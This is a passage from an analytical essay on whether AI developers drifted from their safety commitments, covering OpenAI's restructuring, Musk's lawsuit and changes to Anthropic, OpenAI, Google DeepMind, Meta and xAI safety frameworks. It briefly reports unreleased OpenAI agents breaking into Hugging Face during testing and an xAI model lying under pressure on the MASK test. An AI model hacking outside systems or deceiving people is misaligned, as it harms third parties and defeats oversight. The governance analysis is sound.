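The agreement also makes the mission's wording matter more, since OpenAI had already dropped "safely" from the version in its tax filings. Not For Private Gain quotes a looser version from OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the American government, which described the mission as ensuring that "as AI advances, it benefits everyone".

The version of OpenAI's mission that counts legally is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI agreed that the public benefit corporation would have the same mission and that the restructuring would not change it. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, so safety is still part of it.

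OpenAI also agreed to publish its Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter includes the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Since OpenAI now says that Altman's five newer principles guide its work, either attorney general could reasonably ask which set the company is using. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

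### What the nonprofit gave up

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

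Before this, the nonprofit had reportedly owned about 2% of the business, plus the right to everything above the caps. OpenAI has not disclosed what the caps came to, so suppose they added up to $3 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $40 billion on the old terms and would get $520 billion on the new ones. If it paid out $10 trillion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit about $7 trillion and the new ones $2.6 trillion. The old terms become the better deal at around $4 trillion. (These sums leave out the warrant and any later share issues.)

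So the restructuring left the nonprofit better off in most ordinary futures, but worse off if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the case the caps were designed for. The warrant makes up some of that loss, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would receive from it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported an argument by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

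*Not For Private Gain* warns that the warrant's deadline could make the Foundation favour speed, including when its safety committee rules on a release. The old terms also gave the nonprofit an enormous financial interest in OpenAI's success, but set no deadline.

The Foundation also lost its special claim over AGI, which may matter more than the money because its whole mission concerns AGI. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence did not cover them. A nonprofit with that right could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Under the new deal, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI models once an independent panel has verified them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*).

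### Does the nonprofit really control the company?

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, from December 2024, which would have left the nonprofit with almost no influence. It still called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", a judgment based on comparison with the 2019 structure. Under that structure, the nonprofit managed the whole business and put its mission before profit in every decision. The mission now takes priority only on safety and security.

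OpenAI denies that the mission lost anything. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor 2025), its board chair wrote that the new arrangement kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" and gave the nonprofit major resources before AGI arrives. He said the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. His claim about governance is defensible if one considers only formal powers, because the Foundation can replace the company's entire board, while Anthropic's trust can freely choose only three of seven directors.

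In June 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the exception. When the Foundation reviews the company's decisions, most of its directors are therefore reviewing decisions they helped make. OpenAI argues that separate boards would lead to "fragmented governance". This concern has some merit, because a board of outsiders may know too little to judge when to step in. But an overlapping board gives up much of the independence that made nonprofit control worth having.

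The attorneys general did little about the overlap between the two boards. They required annual training on directors' separate duties and a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring. In June 2026, four months before the deadline, OpenAI's website still described the second appointment as a future step. Even after that appointment, six of the Foundation's eight directors would serve on both boards.

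The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, thinks the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the directors did try to impose their judgment, but their defeat supports his argument more than it weakens it. His objection would be much weaker if the safety committee publicly held back a model that the company's managers wanted to release.

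Shareholders can now also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This is unlikely to happen for now, because if each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to favor it. The Foundation would also appoint the replacement. But its stake shrinks whenever the company sells new shares. OpenAI's $122 billion fundraising in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, would have cut the stake to about 22% if the Foundation bought none of the shares.

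### Musk v. OpenAI

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk was trying to undo the change in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he now owned xAI, a direct competitor. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business inside it. According to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), California's attorney general refused in April 2025 to grant Musk relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf.

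The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it on 18 May, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

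The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026), so OpenAI's win does not mean that a court approved what it did to its mission. It is also unclear whether a donor who sued in time would have won. Musk said he would appeal, but he may struggle because when the deadline for suing passed is a question of fact, and the judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's answer that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

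The verdict shows a practical problem with relying on private lawsuits to prevent drift. All the cut-off dates fell before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the board crisis and the plan to end nonprofit control. A donor who sues as soon as a charity takes investors can show little harm, but one who waits to see whether the investors change the charity may miss the deadline to sue.

### The planned share sale

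OpenAI confirmed on 9 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering. It said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). Advisers told OpenAI it could wait until 2027 or accept a valuation below $1 trillion to go public sooner. Altman called a lower valuation a non-starter, according to a New York Times report cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI may delay public debut until 2027, targets $1 trillion valuation* (2026).

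By December, OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027 and having trouble raising private money in the meantime. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and still had not completed the round, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian report based on the Financial Times. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion.

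OpenAI still depends on new investors after the restructuring. Removing the caps made its shares easier to sell, but it has to keep selling them. If buyers in a public offering decide that the Foundation's powers lower the value of their shares, they could press the Foundation to give up its Class N shares, which its directors are free to do. No report suggests that anyone has asked them to. The 21-day notice would give California a chance to respond before the directors agreed.

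### Why the states succeeded where the board had failed

OpenAI's directors had full legal authority over the company when they fired Sam Altman in 2023, but they agreed to reinstate him within days. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, got OpenAI to abandon its announced plan to end nonprofit control, though neither sat on the board. One important difference is that OpenAI's staff could threaten to quit and leave the directors with an empty company. That threat had no such force against Jennings and Bonta, who didn't have to keep the business running and could wait.

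The attorneys general were also under some pressure. The first commitment in California's agreement concerns the location of OpenAI's headquarters, and in a statement to Fortune (2025), Bonta listed the company's promise to stay in the state among his achievements. A state that wants to keep a company's jobs and taxes is not a fully impartial enforcer. This may be one reason the settlement restored only part of what the nonprofit had held before. The nonprofit kept the power to choose directors and to stop a release, but lost the profit caps, its authority over the rest of the business and its reserved right to govern AGI.

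Even that partial recovery was possible only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic and xAI began as benefit corporations, so no attorney general supervises them on behalf of humanity. Founders who want an outside enforcer therefore have a reason to start as a nonprofit, even though OpenAI had trouble raising money as one. The law could ensure that someone at OpenAI has the power to stop a dangerous model, but the Foundation's directors decide whether to use that power, and nearly all of them also help run the company that wants to sell the model.

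## Did the written safety policies become weaker?

A safety framework should specify when the people who can stop a dangerous model must do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The institute campaigns on AI risk, but the wording of the frameworks mostly supports this conclusion. Some developers, especially Anthropic, also now promise in their frameworks to publish more about the risks they are taking.

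### Anthropic's policy in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The table compares the new version with the original, based on descriptions by Williams and Freund and in Anthropic's changelogs.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a pause | Anthropic lacks the safeguards for the next AI Safety Level when its models are about to reach that level | Missing safeguards are not enough. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model only if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures |
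| Whether rivals' conduct matters | Only in an "extreme emergency" | Yes. It determines whether Anthropic owes more than a basic set of safeguards |
| What Anthropic must publish | No regular assessment of overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, both with redactions |
| Who reviews it | The board approves tests in advance | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals. Outsiders review it in narrow circumstances |

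Anthropic moved its strictest safeguards from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The biggest loss is in security. The old policy called for security that could stop state hackers from stealing Anthropic's more dangerous models, but the company now only recommends this. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing third-level safeguards, whatever rivals do.

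The two remaining promises to delay are narrow. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to finish a model that could automate AI research. One rival has published a convincing safety case and the other has published nothing. Anthropic has not promised to wait in this case, because it has no clear lead and can't show that all its rivals are careful. These promises therefore don't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation.

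Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either promise applies. Both require good evidence about competitors, so uncertainty makes it easier for Anthropic to carry on. Both also cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or greatly speed up research. A model that could help someone design a new pathogen would not count unless it also met that definition.

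### Small changes before the rewrite

Anthropic had been loosening parts of the policy well before 2026. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test its models at least every three months and to keep a safety buffer, so that its current models could be scaled up sixfold before reaching a dangerous threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late. Some had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer.

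Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In version 2.0 of its policy, it extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. Its reasons were sensible. Staff had been rushing tests to meet the deadline, and nobody could predict the buffer with confidence. But in both cases Anthropic changed its rules to match its practice.

Version 2.0 also stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. That ability would now lead to more tests instead. But Anthropic tightened the policy in one respect by adding a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

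In version 2.1 of its safety policy, from March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic said, correctly, that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, but the old promise had forced it to plan ahead.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, changed only a footnote. The third-level security standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new footnote extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the standard was meant to prevent large numbers of people from using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the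 safeguards than through theft by an employee.

That argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard. It could have made the argument when it wrote the standard, before having to meet it.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since the rewrite. The most important changes concern the threshold for automating AI research, because a model has to cross it to count as "highly capable". Both promises to delay and the requirement for outside review depend on that label.

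Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to develop a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. The company then removed it and kept only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of progress into one.

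Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research.

Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. If developers normally improve by a factor of nine each year, with three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, then at double the pace they would make two years' progress in one and improve by a factor of 81 (nine times nine).

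Anthropic also decided not to count AI's contribution if it only keeps progress steady. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but Claude's research makes up the whole difference. Claude would then account for half of all progress without the pace having doubled. Anthropic excludes this case because the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement, and steady progress might not accelerate. That is a fair definition of runaway improvement, but it means AI could do a very large share of the research before Anthropic's commitment to delay applied.

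In May 2026, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately well-resourced team with expert support to cause far more damage than COVID-19. Under the new definition, a model meets it if it could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19.

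The new definition requires less damage but a much more capable model, since a model could help a team greatly without replacing anyone on it. Anthropic said the new definition matched the threat better. The following month it released a stronger model, Fable 5, so it had again revised a threshold shortly before a launch.

In version 3.1, Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where its promises did not require a pause. It described this as a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. The sentence may reassure people about Anthropic's intentions, but the company could consider a pause, decide against it, and still keep its word.

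### What Anthropic made stronger

The new Risk Reports are an improvement. They cover all publicly released models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to say when it thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given rivals' models. It also has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer explains its decisions in such a structured way.

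If Anthropic cites its rivals as part of its reason for going ahead, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs and report what it has done to push for regulation. This makes it harder for Anthropic to use the race as an excuse while doing nothing to slow it.

Anthropic has to arrange an outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The rules for these reviews are strict. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They see almost the whole report and can publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details.

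In April 2026, Anthropic partly fixed this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review at any time and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. But in July it narrowed its promise to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show them to only 200 employees, and the rest see versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material.

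Version 3.0 also gave the trustees a power closer to a veto than their power over directors. The trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on the danger from rivals' models. This check is well placed because a drifting developer would be especially tempted to make that case.

The check has two weaknesses. It applies only to reports in which somebody has decided that the argument about rivals plays "a major role", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on all others. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trustees, without their consent.

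The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the least binding of the additions, because Anthropic calls its contents public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic does promise to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. By early April it had met two goals, including one to launch some ambitious security research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

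### Competitor clauses

In October 2024, Anthropic widened its escape clause to cover any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic would then have had to press the American government to regulate the risk.

OpenAI added its own clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It can adjust its safeguards because of the risk from other companies' models if it meets three conditions, according to the Future of Life Institute:

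- The change does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards still protect people better than the other developers' do, and it explains why it thinks so.

These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, since OpenAI has to stay ahead of its rivals on safety, but the lead can be small. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 50% and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to show that the change would not add to the overall risk, and it could argue that most attackers would use the rival's model anyway.

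A careless rival can therefore lower the standard for every developer whose policy contains such a clause. The danger is greatest if developers make the comparison themselves, because each can find a reason to think its own contribution is small.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also can't be blamed for every change at other companies, because OpenAI had added its competitor clause ten months earlier. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's wider clause of October 2024, but it faced the same competitive pressure and could have reached the idea independently.

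### OpenAI's second rewrite

OpenAI's framework has two main danger levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one at the Critical level could open up new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development and may have to halt development. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders can reject that advice, and the board's safety committee oversees their decisions.

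In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the document no longer fitted its systems. OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

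OpenAI had a good reason to rewrite its safety policy, because it had learned something new and alarming. But the timing was awkward, because the strictest part of the framework was about to apply for the first time. A company in that position could strengthen that part or make it easier to satisfy, and an announcement isn't enough to show which.

One new rule does look stricter. OpenAI now requires monitoring that reads a model's internal activity as it works and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The rule covers reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for every model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power, which is a real sacrifice for a company short of it and harder to dismiss as publicity than a new set of principles. The test of the whole rewrite will be whether OpenAI keeps the competitor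 clause and the duty to halt work on a Critical model that it can't make safe.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has become broader. By April 2026 it covered harmful manipulation, models that act against their developers' wishes, and some risks from models that only staff can use. It recommends stronger security for more dangerous models, with the highest level for those that could automate AI research.

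But one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" earlier versions' commitments to pause. The framework has also become vaguer about who decides how to respond to a dangerous model. Version 2.0 named internal councils that might approve a response, whereas version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Outsiders can't tell who could stop a release if Google's executives wanted it to go ahead.

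Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, adding the risk of losing control of a model. The institute's reviewers praised its work on how disasters might happen but thought Meta had weakened its commitment to pausing. Meta does not publish the test results that would trigger its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it gives its board no power over releases.

Meta's definition of its Critical level includes models whose release could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta can't prevent. The word "uniquely" could work as a competitor clause, because a model doesn't uniquely enable a catastrophe that a rival's model would also enable.

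xAI was not among the four developers that the institute accused of retreating, but it had promised much less. Its August 2025 framework defines a catastrophe as more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is usefully precise. It doesn't link its danger thresholds to particular safeguards or name anyone who can hold a model back. Comparing texts for signs of weakening is unfair to developers that promised a lot and lenient on those that never did.

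American law may also affect how these documents read. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic does this through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers hacking and nuclear weapons, among other risks. It therefore still has rules on those two subjects, although version 3.0 of its voluntary policy omits them. The law makes broken promises more costly but lets developers set their own thresholds, which could make developers more likely to keep their promises or encourage them to promise less.

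#### Google's weapons pledge

Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed things Google would not build, including weapons and any surveillance tools that violated international norms. Google deleted that list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, defended the new principles by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should win it.

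Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These are worthwhile aims, but the old pledge was much easier to enforce. In 2019, an employee who learned of a weapons contract could say that it broke the rules. Now the employee would have to argue that the oversight is inadequate or the harm too great, and managers can sincerely disagree.

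The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company can do military work and still test its models carefully, so these reversals are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than the changes to pause commitments. But they show that competition can lead a developer to drop a rule it had presented as a matter of principle.

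### How outsiders graded the frameworks

For the Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. It sent the evidence to seven outside experts. Each expert gave a grade from A to F to each area they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six results.

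| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |

Anthropic got the best grade for its framework even though the reviewers wanted it to reverse the February rewrite. The grades measure how good a framework is now, so a developer can get the top grade while its promises become weaker. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

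The index is a useful summary of expert opinion, but not a neutral measurement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given higher grades. The French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. The reviewers also had to rely largely on what companies chose to disclose.

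Williams and Freund, giving their own views and not GovAI's, at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite but changed their minds after studying it more closely. They pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use, and thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap made up for some of what the rewrite had removed. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

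Williams and Freund broadly agree with the institute's panel on what the texts say, but they disagree about how much the old promise was worth. The panel wants a pause that applies whatever rivals do, so it thinks the rewrite removed the most valuable part of the policy. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they thought it had given up less. The index's finding about weaker pledges therefore holds up well, because it doesn't depend on the panel's view of the danger, although the index's grades depend on that view much more.

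### Did Anthropic learn or drift?

The four tests for telling learning from drift give a mixed result for Anthropic's pause commitment, and the replacement is its weakest point.

The reasons for the change were only partly new. The people who designed these policies had already discussed competition in 2023. Anthropic's difficulty in interpreting its tests is a better reason, but it was partly known too. Anthropic had written in the changelog for version 2.0 that the science of testing was too immature for confident predictions about safety margins, and it kept the pause commitment for another 16 months. By 2026, it had also learned how much work the third-level safeguards took and could see that governments were less interested in regulation than it had hoped.

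Keeping the promise might have required Anthropic to delay for years or achieve security that no company knew how to provide. Dropping that requirement helped Anthropic, so outsiders should want strong evidence that the change was justified.

The timing could have been worse, since Anthropic acted before it had to pause for any model. It also explained the decision openly. Removing the lower threshold for AI research looks worse, because the company had just said how hard it was to show that its models hadn't crossed that threshold.

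The replacement is weaker than what it replaced. A Risk Report can embarrass Anthropic, and the trustees can refuse to approve one in some circumstances, but the company no longer has to stop when safeguards are missing. It could have kept a more limited promise, such as a pause of up to three months whenever it can't make a strong case that a model is safe. That would have avoided the multi-year halt it feared while keeping some restraint.

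How much was lost depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old promise, which nobody outside the company can know. Someone who put the chance at 2% can reasonably prefer regular reports to the promise, but someone who put it at 30% would need very good reports to make up for losing it.

Anthropic's future reports should help settle one part of the disagreement. If Holden Karnofsky was right about the pressure the old policy put on risk assessments, Anthropic should now find it easier to admit that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The early signs are not very encouraging. In the five months after the rewrite, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research twice and its threshold for new weapons once. Anthropic says these thresholds are hard to define, and it may be right, but it would be more convincing if it didn't change the definitions as its models approached the thresholds.

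## Did the developers' conduct change?

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. That month it also refused terms that the Pentagon wanted for the military use of Claude, and the American government penalised it for refusing. Someone who read only the safety policy would think Anthropic had become less careful, but the Pentagon dispute alone might give the opposite impression. Conduct is a better guide than written policy to how much a developer cares about safety, but outsiders see much less of it.

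### Why costly acts are better evidence

Careful and careless developers both make safety promises, because publishing one requires almost no immediate sacrifice. Outsiders can learn more from actions that lose a developer money, time or customers, because a developer that didn't care about safety would usually avoid such actions.

How much more depends on the circumstances. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be careful or to care only about its reputation. The first two columns of numbers below give invented probabilities that each kind of developer would act in a given way, and the last column is calculated from them.

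| What the developer does | Chance if it is careful | Chance if it cares only about its reputation | How likely it is to be careful, given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety promise | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Delays a launch when rivals are close and nothing has gone wrong | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Delays a launch when it is a year ahead | 70% | 35% | 67% |
| Delays a launch after a public disaster | 90% | 70% | 56% |

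A developer with a long lead can delay and still be ahead, so even a careless one might do so for the good publicity. After a disaster, customers and regulators demand a response, and a developer that cares only about its reputation will probably give them one. It earns little credit for responding, but carrying on would look terrible. On these numbers, a developer that did not delay after the disaster would have only a 25% chance of being careful.

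One bad act isn't enough to show drift, because the developer may never have been careful. Outsiders also rarely hear when managers quietly delay a launch or skip a test, so the public record leaves out some of the evidence for and against drift.

### Promises that developers did not keep

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the Superalignment team never came close to getting that much and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. This matches Jan Leike's public complaint when he left OpenAI.

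The pledge should have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had in 2023 and none of what it bought later. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), the whole pledge would have been less than 1% of its total by 2026. OpenAI could reply that the four years were not up when it disbanded the team, and that other teams continued alignment research. Outsiders cannot check how much computing power those teams received without OpenAI's figures. But computing power was the resource its product teams most wanted, and the reports suggest that they usually won the competition for it. This is fairly good evidence about OpenAI's priorities in 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence that those priorities had changed, since the leaders may never have taken the pledge as seriously as the team did.

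Developers also made promises to the White House in 2023 on subjects such as outside testing and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

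A zero for security could mean that a company's security was poor, or that it was good but undisclosed. The study scored the companies only once, so it shows how well they accounted for their promises but not whether they were getting better or worse. OpenAI ranked first, but the method lets a company score well by publishing a lot, even if it breaks a promise that the rubric doesn't cover.

xAI was not one of the 16, but it produced the plainest case of a developer ignoring its own rule. In August 2025, it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for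 coding.

xAI had just written the rule and had not set separate limits for chat and coding models, though a company could reasonably do so. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog, adds that losing control is arguably a bigger risk with coding models, because they act with less supervision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit at 49%. None of this is strong evidence of drift, because xAI had shown little sign of being careful beforehand.

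OpenAI and Google each faced narrower disputes over their own rules in February 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in hacking. Critics read its Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to measure that ability.

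Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then said that Google had carried out more. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher suspects that the upgrade had been running on that model.

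Both companies may have tested more than they published. But each resolved an uncertain point in the way that allowed it to release its product, and decided for itself whether it had followed its own rules, with no outside judge.

Dustin Moskovitz and some of Anthropic's staff disagree about whether the company's early restraint was ever a promise. Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on the answer, but its conduct had changed by 2024 either way. A careful developer might have made the same change once several rivals had comparable models, since holding back then achieves less, but it would also have been the natural choice for a developer that had begun to care more about winning.

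### Anthropic's restricted model and the Pentagon

Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, giving up the chance to sell its strongest model to everyone else. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards against dangerous uses in hacking, biology and chemistry. According to NPR, the original Mythos was still restricted after Anthropic's share sale.

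Restricting a finished model for two months cost Anthropic revenue. People who think success erodes commitments should count this as a real sacrifice, because they expect developers to avoid such losses. But Anthropic kept using the model itself, so its researchers still had their best tool. Tom's Hardware reported that in an April internal test of how much each model could speed up training code, an early version of Mythos made the code run about 52 times as fast. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had made it run roughly three times as fast.

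Anthropic also believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time. A developer that cared only about its reputation might well have held the model back too, because a wave of break-ins by criminals using Claude would have been ruinous, and because having a product too powerful to sell is flattering to its developer.

The Pentagon dispute is better evidence. Anthropic had supplied Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir since November 2024, but it objected to two uses, autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations broke down in February 2026, and the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security".

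Losing the Pentagon contract was probably the smaller part of the harm to Anthropic. The 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, while Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year by early 2026. The designation threatened much more, because it gave other government contractors a reason to drop Claude. It also put Anthropic on bad terms with a government that could regulate it. No public estimate covers all of these effects.

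Reputation alone does not easily explain the refusal. Refusing may have pleased staff and some customers, but signing would have been easier for a company four months away from filing to go public. Anthropic had no recent scandal to live down, and its lead in models gave it little protection from the government.

Neither case, however, shows Anthropic slowing its model development. The Pentagon dispute was about how a customer could use Claude, and did not limit how fast Anthropic could build its next model.

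### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did slow down somewhat, stopping part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with the affected work until it met new requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

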